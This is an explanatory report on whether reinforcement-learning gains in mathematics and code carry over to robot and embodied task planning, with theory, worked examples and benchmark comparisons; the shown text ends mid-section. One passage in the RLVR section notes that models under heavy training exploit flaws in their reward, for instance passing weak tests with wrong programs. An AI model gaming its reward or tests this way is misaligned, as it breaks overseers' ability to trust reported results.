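# Whether reasoning gains in mathematics and code transfer to physical and embodied task planning

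## What the question asks and what would answer it

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Since about 2024, their developers have added a stage of training on mathematics and programming problems, in which the model writes out some reasoning, gives an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. Models trained this way are much better at both subjects, but whether they also become better at planning tasks in the physical world is still an open question. Such planning includes choosing the order in which to clear a table, or working out which object a robot must move before it can reach another. Planning is embodied when the planner has a body, real or simulated, and must perceive its surroundings and act in them. Whether the gains transfer matters for robotics and for deciding whether they amount to more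 general intelligence or to skill in two subjects that suit computers.

The question matters in practice because mathematical answers are much easier to check than physical tasks. A computer can check the solution of an equation in a fraction of a second. Checking whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher takes a robot, dishes and time, and someone must put everything back before the next attempt. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), which describes a family of models for reasoning about physical scenes, adds that training in real environments can endanger the machine and anything near it. If practice at algebra made a model better at planning housework, developers could get part of that skill with almost no physical trials.

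### Training on answers that a machine can check

The method's name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training open language models. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In the older form used for language models, the reward came from a second neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function, a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other.

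*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, sets out the procedure in detail. For each question the model wrote 16 separate answers. In mathematics it had to put the final result in a set place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of prepared test cases did the checking. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

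$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of producing that answer again. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 each, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the required format but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Reasoning habits that lead to right answers become more frequent, and the hope of transfer depends on some of those habits being useful elsewhere.

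Mathematics and code suit this procedure for three reasons. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematical problems are well-posed and have unambiguous solutions, often a single number, which is how mathematics became the usual stand-in for reasoning in general. Tools for checking answers also already exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra software, proof checkers and unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one). Finally, problems are plentiful. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, each with its own checker, that produce unlimited new puzzles at adjustable difficulty.

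Exactness matters because a model under heavy training tends to exploit flaws in its reward. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks for this reason. Exact rules reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a wrong program can still pass a weak set of tests. Speed matters too, and DeepSeek did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because each evaluation took too long. A physical chore would usually be even slower to check, and harder to check by rule.

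### Planning, motion and control

"Planning" has a narrower meaning in robotics than in ordinary speech. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), distinguishes task planning from motion planning. In task planning, a list of facts describes the world. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it changes. The survey's example has one robot, a pizza, a book and four locations. Five variables (where the robot is, where the pizza is, where the book is, what the robot holds, whether the pizza is cooked) give 600 possible states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The planner must find a sequence of actions from the starting state to one where the pizza is cooked and on the plate. Researchers commonly write such problems in a formal language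 called PDDL, and general search programs can solve them.

Motion planning searches for a continuous, collision-free path through the robot's possible joint positions. Low-level control, the layer below, directly sets joint forces, positions or gripper movements and corrects them as the robot moves.

The layers affect each other. Garrett and colleagues imagine a robot that has to put a pot on a particular burner. Going to the pot, picking it up, carrying it over and putting it down is faultless as a task plan, but it fails if a kettle is standing on the burner. The geometry then requires a different plan, in which the robot moves the kettle first. A model could therefore reason perfectly from the facts it has and still fail because it lacks one that it would have had to see. The survey also covers only worlds in which every action works as intended and the planner knows the complete state,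 and neither is true of kitchens.

How much of this work a language model must do depends on the control interface, the set of commands it uses to act on the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, used several. The model did the most work when it set motor torques, and the least when it gave steering instructions to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns such instructions into coordinated joint movements. In between, the model wrote a controller in code or trained one.

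Many pretrained policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the term to RT-2, a system that expressed robot actions as text tokens. An earlier review, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), defines a VLA as a system that takes images and a verbal instruction and directly generates control commands; it excludes models that only choose from a set of predefined skills. According to *MANGO* (2026), a VLA receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state at each step, and returns a short sequence of actions, often target positions for the gripper. The robot's built-in controller works out the joint movements. Because each output covers several moments, a network that runs only a few times a second can still move an arm smoothly.

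A general-purpose model, by contrast, needs a harness before it can move anything. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A wider sense suits robots better and covers all the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to issue actions.

### One chore at five levels

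Tests of "physical planning" differ so much that two of them may have little in common. Moving dishes from a table into a dishwasher, for example, can appear in at least five forms.

| Form of the task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Text puzzle | A written list of objects, positions and permitted actions | An ordered list of actions |
| Question about a photograph | A picture of the table and the open dishwasher | An answer, such as which item to move first |
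| Simulated household agent | A view of a simulated kitchen, renewed after each action | One action at a time until the table is clear |
| Robot program | A list of functions such as "find", "grasp" and "place" | Code that calls them on a robot |
| Direct movement | Camera images and readings from the arm, over and over | Gripper motions or motor torques |

In the text puzzle, the rules might be that the robot can hold one thing at a time, that a glass stands on one of the plates, and that nobody can reach the lower rack while the upper one is pulled out. The only difficulty is putting the steps in the right order. A program can check the answer by stepping through it, as with a unit test. Stojanovski and colleagues list planning among their constraint puzzles. Such a puzzle closely resembles problems in mathematics and code. Improvement on it after formal training would be transfer to planning,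 but hardly to anything physical.

The photograph adds perception to the task. The model has to see that the glass is on the plate, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the image rather than from poor planning. A rule can still check the answer if the question has fixed options. *Cosmos-Reason1* trains on multiple-choice questions about videos. A program generates some of these questions from the video itself, for instance by asking whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. The same paper lists four demands that set embodied reasoning apart from mathematics and programming: making sense of incomplete sensory input, predicting the effects of actions, respecting physical constraints, and learning from interaction. It leaves the last to future work, and questions about recorded scenes could hardly test it, since the model's answers don't change the scene.

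A simulated household adds uncertainty. The agent sees only part of the room, has to look for the cutlery, and may have to change its plan when a grasp fails. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 20-step chore in about 36% of attempts. However, the simulator can easily restore a broken glass, and many simulated kitchens treat "pick up the plate" as a single command, which removes the physics of gripping.

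When a program runs on a real robot, some actions, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. Language models have written robot programs for some years, and *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) cites *Code as Policies* (2023) among the early work. The functions these programs call hide motion planning and control from the model. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its own Project Fetch, in which employees and the company's model Claude programmed a robot dog, but no task required the model to develop a policy for driving the joints. Robot programs also create an ambiguity specific to this subject, because a model trained on code may do better simply by writing better code, without understanding a physical setting such as a kitchen any better.

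Controlling movement directly adds time pressure. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second, while a language model that writes no reasoning produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They therefore paused the simulator while the model computed its next command, so their results show what the model could do if it were fast enough. The pressure is lower for an arm bolted to a worktop, which can usually wait above the plate. It is highest for a model that reasons at length before every command, and RLVR on mathematics tends to produce long reasoning.

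### What counts as transfer

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for the effect of learning one thing on how well a person does another, and the definition for models is similar but can be stricter, because a model can be copied. Take one base model and make two copies. Train one by RLVR on mathematics and code, and leave the other alone. Then give both the same physical task, which neither copy met in that training:

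$$\text{transfer} = \text{score}_{\text{with formal training}} - \text{score}_{\text{without}}$$

The result may be positive, zero or negative. Stojanovski and colleagues apply this method to puzzles by training a model on one category and comparing its performance on another with that of the original model. Huan and colleagues use a relative version, in which they express the gain on each test as a share of the base model's score, average these shares over a group of tests, and divide the result by the same average for mathematics. Their index measures how much of the mathematical gain carries over, but it is sensitive to low starting points. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as a 100% gain, while a rise from 60 to 70 counts as a 17% gain. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index, since that gain is the divisor.

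The two copies must have the same harness and the same reasoning budget, meaning the amount of text they may write before answering. A copy that has merely learned to put its answer where the checker reads it will score higher without planning any better. "Without formal training" here means without the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model, like most such models, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so comparing the copies shows what the reinforcement learning adds but not how a model with no exposure to either subject would perform. The test may also be familiar from training. Standard control exercises appear often in training text, so Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game that no model could have encountered before.

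Most public discussion starts from a weaker observation, that a company's new model does better than its last one at both mathematics and operating a robot. Isola wrote in September 2026 that the old objections to language models controlling robots were beginning to give way with models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. That may well be right, but it would not show that training in mathematics helped. The new model may be larger, or its harness may offer better tools. It may have seen more images and video, which would improve its perception, or it may have trained on robot recordings or simulated rooms. Any of these could raise the robotics score while the formal training raised the mathematics score, so both scores could rise from release to release without any transfer.

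Some published models combine several kinds of training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but the better-known R1 also learned from worked examples and from rewards for being helpful in general conversation. The training data of *Cosmos-Reason1* combine physical scenes with reasoning text produced by R1, so an improvement over its base model has at least two possible sources.

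### The kinds of evidence, and how much each can bear

Theoretical arguments come first here. They give reasons to expect or doubt transfer and suggest at which of the five levels it should weaken, but they cannot show that transfer happens.

Controlled training experiments that test planning in text give the best evidence of cause, because the experimenters make both copies of the model themselves. But their results cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Retraining is expensive, so the models are mostly small (Stojanovski and colleagues used models of 3 billion parameters), and the text puzzle leaves out everything that makes the other forms of the chore hard.

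Experiments with images and embodied tasks are closer to physical planning, but many of them don't test transfer from mathematics or code. If a model improves at housework after reinforcement learning on housework, that shows the method works for housework, but not whether training in mathematics would help. Such an experiment is evidence about transfer only if it compares two copies of a model that are identical except that one was trained in mathematics or code.

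Researchers can compare released reasoning and non-reasoning models on planning benchmarks, which lets them study models far too large for most of them to retrain. The best pairs share a base model, because each further difference between the two models makes it harder to isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code.

Tests that keep the model fixed and vary the control interface directly measure one confound, the interface's effect on a robotics score. Comparisons between general-purpose models and specialised robot models show what each can do in practice, but the models differ in nearly everything, especially robot data. Tests on real robots also tend to have small samples because physical trials happen one after another, and Berman and colleagues could run only a few. If two models each attempt a chore ten times with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the difference between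 their success rates has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects researchers would hope to find.

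## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

Algebra and housework have no objects in common, so practice at one can improve the other only through something more abstract, usually thought to be a set of reasoning habits. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes four: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (reasoning from the goal towards the starting point). *Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds summarisation (writing down which subtasks are finished and what remains). In planning, this amounts to keeping track of the state of the world.

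### What proofs, programs and plans share

All five habits are useful in the dishwasher chore. Reasoning backwards from "the plate is in the lower rack" shows that the planner must first push in the upper rack. Tracking the state shows that the gripper is still holding a fork, and checking the plan before moving shows that a later step needs the gripper empty. The planner can then backtrack and reorder the steps.

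The resemblance goes further, because PDDL can express many physical tasks as formal problems. According to *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024), a PDDL description consists of a "domain", which defines the possible facts and actions, and a "problem", which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. For example, the action "pick up the glass" might require an empty gripper and nothing on top of the glass. Its effects would be that the gripper holds the glass and the plate underneath is clear.

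A valid plan resembles a proof. The initial facts serve as axioms, the actions as rules of inference and the goal as the theorem, and a program can check each step. Unlike a step in a proof, however, an action can make an earlier fact false. For example, a gripper is no longer empty once it has closed on a glass. In this respect a plan is closer to a computer program, whose variables change as it runs. Practice at tracing code may therefore help more with planning than practice at writing proofs.

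He, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *ProtoReasoning* that transfer happens when two problems share an underlying structure, a "reasoning prototype", however different they look. When they added about 4,200 problems in Prolog, a logic programming language, and 2,400 in PDDL to the training of a 150-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 46.7% to 53.0% on an internal planning test and from 72% to 73% on a mathematics competition. In another experiment, training on 453 logic puzzles written in Prolog helped with similar puzzles about as much as training on the same puzzles in ordinary language, which suggests that a model can learn a problem's structure separately from its wording.

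However, the planning gain came from training on planning, and the model learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. Only the mathematics score measures transfer between the two subjects, and that transfer is from planning to mathematics. The direction matters because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual environments for training models, reinforcement learning on logic puzzles raised scores on "cognition" puzzles by 11.0 points, while training on cognition puzzles raised logic scores by only 5.8.

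Whether reinforcement learning strengthens the right habits is less certain. Gandhi and colleagues used it to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked fairly often, reached about 60% accuracy, and Llama reached about 30%. Llama caught up when it was first trained on examples containing these habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

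But when those examples contained all four habits, the reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Guessing takes little effort in Countdown, and late in training Qwen tried one candidate solution after another until one worked. A robot can't do that with a stack of glasses unless it can first predict the outcomes accurately, so a physical planner may need the subgoal setting and backward chaining that this training weakened.

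Work on composition, the combining of known skills in new ways, gives some support to the case for transfer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) treats Countdown solutions as trees of smaller calculations and finds that trained models can solve problems with more numbers than they saw in training, and with new tree shapes. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions such as *f* and *g* but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use the same skill in new settings. If a model already knows the individual steps of a chore, practice at combining steps elsewhere might help it put them together.

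### What a formal problem leaves out

A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a kitchen task may depend on conditions nobody has listed. AI researchers call the impossibility of listing every precondition of a real action the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and however many conditions one adds, someone can think of another. Similarly, a PDDL description of the dishwasher is adequate only if nothing it leaves out affects the task.

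The shared habits of checking and backtracking also change once the task is physical. A mathematician can verify a line by rereading it, but a robot has to look at its surroundings, where the glass it needs may be hidden behind a pot. If it breaks the glass, it can't undo the mistake as it could a failed line of algebra. The best next step may also be to open a cupboard just to find out what is inside. Ordinary mathematics problems give no practice at this because they provide all the information at the start.

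Contact and timing have even less in common with written problems. How firmly to hold a wet glass depends on its weight, the friction and the softness of the gripper. People can do this without being able to explain how, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed of many skills, so text probably contains little of the relevant knowledge. Long reasoning can also take more time than a physical task allows, as it does when a model controls a robot directly.

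Even within formal tasks, a missing skill can block transfer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained to build binary search trees, which store numbers in order, and then tested on KD-trees, which do a similar job for points in space but need one extra operation, splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Practice on the simpler trees did not transfer strongly. Physical tasks also require perception and grip, which are much larger gaps than one extra operation. *Vero* (2026), which presents a recipe for reinforcement learning on images, also reports that models learned skills specific to their training tasks. Models trained on charts learned to analyse axes, those trained on spatial tasks learned to simulate physical states, and no universal way of reasoning emerged.

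These objections are weaker if other components handle perception and movement. One program can list the objects in a camera image, and a pretrained policy can control the gripping. The language model then receives something close to a formal problem, so skill at formal problems should help. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a task is formal once engineers have divided it up, and how often the other components give the model wrong information.

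### Moravec's paradox

The best-known argument that physical skills are a separate problem comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that evolution had refined human perception and movement over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent, the "thinnest veneer of human thought", and seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

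*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends a more careful version of the evolutionary argument. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and the genome is far too small to specify the strength of each. Evolution must therefore have shaped how the brain learns, with only a few basic instincts built in. For skills that are old and valuable for survival, such as perception and movement, selection was long and strong enough to do this well. On this account, brains have better learning algorithms for movement than engineers have yet found, and training on mathematics would not narrow that gap.

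The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it, and that the pattern may come from which tasks researchers find interesting. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but neither task attracts much discussion. Ignoring such tasks makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. The paradox also failed as a forecast. People used it to explain why computer vision was so difficult, until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012.

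Narayanan's reply weakens the claim that robotics must stay hard, but it doesn't make transfer more likely. He also argues that reasoning systems do well in closed domains with fully specified rules and badly in open ones, and that "abstract" reasoning may not exist as a separate skill. If he is right, a model's gains in mathematics are poor evidence that it will plan better in an open setting such as a kitchen.

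Moravec's own view leaves more room for transfer to task planning. The reasoning programs he praised included STRIPS, which, as Narayanan explains, solved problems such as how to stack blocks. So Moravec thought choosing the order of steps was easy for computers. His paradox concerns perception and control, and is a weak argument against transfer to planning in text.

### LeCun's argument that text is not enough

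Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, bases his objection on the data that models learn from. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he gave the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain through roughly a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

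All the text on the internet would take a person some 400,000 years to read, but it amounts to about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through sight, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The Decoder reports that he cites the lack of capable household robots as further proof, because he thinks the machines are good enough but the AI controlling them is not.

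One argument against transfer is that training on mathematics adds no physical knowledge. The reward for a correct integral doesn't depend on how a wet glass behaves, so a model that doesn't already know this won't learn it by solving integrals.

One reply is that a byte count measures signal, much of which is redundant because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. LeCun accepts this but thinks video is still rich in information about how the world works. Erdil goes further, arguing that leading AI systems already use much more data than a brain does and need better algorithms. However, he gives no figure for vision, and he and LeCun may be counting different things. LeCun also mentions that blind children learn through touch. They develop normal human intelligence without any of the visual data, so LeCun's total can't be the minimum that intelligence requires, though they do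 have bodies with which to explore the world.

A more direct reply to LeCun's argument is that transfer doesn't require new physical knowledge. A base model was trained on many descriptions of kitchens, and many current models were also trained on images and video. If a model has learned that wet glass is slippery but seldom uses the fact, training that makes it check its plans could help. In that case, LeCun's argument limits the possible gain but doesn't rule it out. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he also made the stronger claim that language models cannot plan at all, which experiments can test directly.

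### Reinforcement learning as a choice among strategies

None of these arguments explains why training on mathematics might make a model worse at something else. *Gym-V* reports such cases and explains that training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea into a mathematical theory that covers both gains and losses.

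They assume that a model answers in two stages. Given a problem $x$, it first selects a strategy $z$ and then executes it to produce an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. Each problem has a set $M$ of valid strategies, those that can lead to a right answer. Training rewards right answers and penalizes departures from the base model's preferences. The main theorem describes the result of training as that penalty shrinks towards zero.

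The result on a new problem depends on its overlap with the training problems, meaning how similar they are in the model's internal numerical representation. Each training problem adds its overlap to the score of every strategy that is valid for it. The set $S$ contains only the strategies with the highest total score, including any ties. For example, if the new problem overlaps with two training problems by 0.6 and 0.3, a strategy valid for both scores 0.9 and one valid only for the first scores 0.6, so the second strategy is not in $S$.

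In the limit, reinforcement learning removes every strategy outside $S$ and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest. The new probability of choosing a valid strategy is

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability. The numerator covers strategies that are both valid and supported by training, and the denominator covers everything that training supports.

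Suppose a model has three strategies for a household task, and training on mathematics supports two of them.

| Strategy | Base probability | In S? | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason backwards from the goal | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Track the state after each step | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Look again before each step | 0.2 | No | 0 |

If tracking the state is the only valid strategy for the physical task, the model's chance of choosing correctly rises from 0.3 to 0.375. If the robot can succeed only by looking again, perhaps because people keep moving the dishes, that chance falls from 0.2 to 0. Looking again never helped with a mathematics problem, so the model learned not to do it.

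A partial match can also do harm. If tracking the state and looking again would both work, the base model chooses a valid strategy half the time, but the trained model does so only 37.5% of the time. Training helps when valid strategies make up a larger share of $S$ than of the base model's choices overall. Similarity between tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit, because overlap determines which preferences carry over, and those may be the wrong ones. If a physical task has no overlap with the training problems, the theorem predicts no change.

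The probability of "look again" falls to exactly zero only in the limit. Suppose instead that the penalty keeps a weight of 0.5, that there is a single training problem with an overlap of 1, and that the model executes valid strategies on it perfectly. The same equations then give "look again" a probability of about 0.03, so a robot with only one attempt would still be unlikely to use it.

Cheng and colleagues use the same framework to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked examples. SFT supports only the strategies the examples demonstrate, whereas reinforcement learning supports every strategy that is valid for the training problems. If every worked example in the table's case had reasoned backwards from the goal, SFT would have eliminated state tracking too, even though it was just as valid. The theory therefore gives a reason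 to expect reinforcement learning to preserve more of what a base model can do on other problems. The paper's experiments, which include planning in text, show both gains and losses.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The proof assumes that the training problems are orthogonal, meaning that no two overlap, but real mathematics problems often resemble one another. The result also holds for problems whose representations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but the representation must still have at least as many dimensions as there are training problems.

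The proof also assumes that the feature maps, the functions that turn a problem into numbers, stay fixed. Under this assumption, training can change which strategy a model is most likely to use for a given representation, but not the representation itself. In practice, reinforcement learning usually updates the network that produces the representation. Training might therefore teach a model to represent a crowded dishwasher and a packing puzzle similarly, a change the theorem does not cover.

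A third assumption is that all tasks draw on one fixed library of strategies, each of which the base model already uses with some probability, however small. When Cheng and colleagues compared solutions before and after training, 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This result is compatible with the assumption, because 16 attempts would miss a strategy with a 5% probability about 44% of the time. The experiments on composition challenge the assumption more strongly. *Primitives and Paths* takes them as evidence that changing the frequency of existing behaviour can't explain every gain from reinforcement learning. If models can build new strategies from old parts, the theorem understates what training can add.

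The theorem's largest omission for physical tasks is perception. It assumes that the model has received the problem in full, but a robot that overlooks the glass on the plate is solving a different problem from the one in front of it. Adding execution to the example shows part of the effect of perception errors. If the answers to physical and mathematical problems are also assumed to have no features in common, training does not change how well the model executes each strategy on the physical task. Suppose that state tracking is the only valid strategy and that it succeeds only 40% of the time because the model misreads images. Training then raises overall success from 12% to 15%. Better vision that doubled the success rate of execution would raise overall success from 12% to 24% with no change in strategy. How severe such bottlenecks are on real systems has to be measured.

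The theory also assumes a single choice of strategy followed by a single answer, whereas a robot receives new observations after every action and may have to change its approach. *Gym-V* notes that over repeated turns, perception errors build up and the model's behaviour gradually drifts. The theorem includes no penalty for time or for actions that can't be undone.

Even for planning in text, the theorem is easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them. A prediction would require knowing how much each training problem overlaps with the new task and which strategies are valid for each. Without that information, either a gain or a loss fits the theory, because both can be explained by whether the training supported the right strategies.

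## Training on mathematics and code, testing on planning in text

The theory allows either a gain or a loss, so researchers have to train a model and test it. Several groups have done this with open models, which anyone can copy and retrain, comparing the retrained copies with the original on tests that include planning in text.

### What the planning tests ask

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. ACPBench (Action, Change and Planning) consists of short questions about formally described problems, such as whether an action is possible in a given state or whether a list of actions reaches the goal. The questions are yes/no or multiple-choice, so a model never has to write a whole plan.

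BoxNet, one of the puzzle generators in Reasoning Gym, does require a whole plan. Robot arms stand in a grid, one to a square, and each can reach only the boxes in its own square. An arm can put a box on a target of the same colour in that square, or pass the box to a neighbouring square. The model has to get every box to its target. Here is a small problem with the same structure as one that Cheng and colleagues describe:

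| Square | Boxes | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Red, blue | Red |
| Middle | None | Blue |
| Right | Green | Green |

Two steps are enough. In the first, the left arm passes the blue box to the middle square while the right arm places the green box. In the second, the left arm places the red box and the middle arm places the blue one. A plan that starts with the middle arm placing the blue box fails because the box isn't in the middle square yet.

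This task is a text puzzle about robot arms. The model receives every position in writing and answers in structured text, and physical failures such as a dropped box never occur.

### A first comparison on the same problems

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two more copies by SFT on the larger Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same problems, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. One of these copies learned from solutions written with the larger model's long "thinking" mode on, and the other from solutions written with it off.

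The researchers' relative index of transfer is, in full,

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

where $B_g$ is a group of benchmarks and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. The "other" group contains ACPBench and tests of science, medicine and programming. A separate index covers tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

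Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8% and the ACPBench planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%. Most of the 55-point gain on ACPBench probably doesn't reflect better planning. Blind guessing on questions with fixed options should score well above 10.7%, so the original model probably gave answers in a form the grader didn't accept. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model on the same benchmark, and from that baseline the gain would be 11 points.

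The low starting score also largely determines the index. ACPBench supplies 87% of the relative gain that the copy trained with reinforcement learning made across its group of four tests. That copy's index works out to about 84% from the published scores, although the paper gives 79.6%. The index would have been about 14% if the starting score on ACPBench had been 54.3% instead of 10.7%.

The copy that imitated solutions without thinking improved the least in mathematics, and its gain was so small that its index is 741.5%, by far the highest of the three. The raw scores are therefore a better guide than the index.

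Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for more than 20 released reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher values than those trained by SFT, across sizes and model families. But these models also differ in their data and much else, so the three copies of Qwen are better evidence about the effect of the training method.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

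The paper's main conclusion is that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers widely, while SFT often damages other abilities. On planning, however, the SFT copies scored slightly higher, with 68.6% and 69.3% on ACPBench against 65.4% for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also had an advantage on other tests. It raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while SFT on the thinking solutions lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the reinforcement-learning copy stayed close to the base score of 69.2%, but the same SFT copy fell to 42.3%, a loss that would matter in a household robot even if its planning improved.

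To see why, the researchers examined how far training had moved each copy from the original. They recorded the internal activations at every layer, reduced them to the two directions in which they varied most, and measured the distance between their average positions before and after training. On the non-mathematical reasoning tests, the mean distance was 3.5 for reinforcement learning, 6.7 for SFT with thinking and 10.9 for SFT without it.

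They then checked how highly the original model ranked each token (a word or part of a word) that a trained copy wrote, at the same point in the text. The average difference was about one place after reinforcement learning and more than ten after SFT without thinking. In a puzzle about the relative weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after SFT. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT copy filled its reasoning with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as if it were checking a calculation.

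These measurements fit the theoretical expectation that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model. They help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but not why a model would plan better, since the SFT copy without thinking moved furthest from the original and still had the highest ACPBench score.

Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 40,000 solutions by the same larger model, and this time reinforcement learning scored higher on ACPBench, at 66.1% against 61.8% for SFT. The differences in the two comparisons are small and in opposite directions, so neither method has a dependable advantage on this test for this model. Their SFT copies also scored zero on two other benchmarks, one on science and one on spotting false statements. These zeros look more like the result of unusable answers than of lost knowledge, so SFT may damage a model's knowledge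 less than its scores suggest.

### The same mathematics, two different models

Because a result on one model may not hold for another, Cheng and colleagues trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the earlier study's collection. Each run lasted 200 updates, with 512 problems per update and 16 answers per problem, or about two passes through the problems. They trained another copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added, rewarding each program by the share of ten tests it passed.

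Two of their benchmarks, ACPBench and ToolUse, relate to planning and acting. ToolUse requires a correctly formed command to a piece of software, much as a robot program would call "grasp" or "place".

| Test | Model | Original | SFT on mathematics | RL on mathematics | RL on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | Qwen | 54.3% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| ACPBench | Gemma | 69.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% | not trained |
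| ToolUse | Qwen | 30.9% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 20.6% |
| ToolUse | Gemma | 43.3% | 9.3% | 52.6% | not trained |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made Qwen better at questions about plans and worse at issuing commands. It did the reverse to Gemma.

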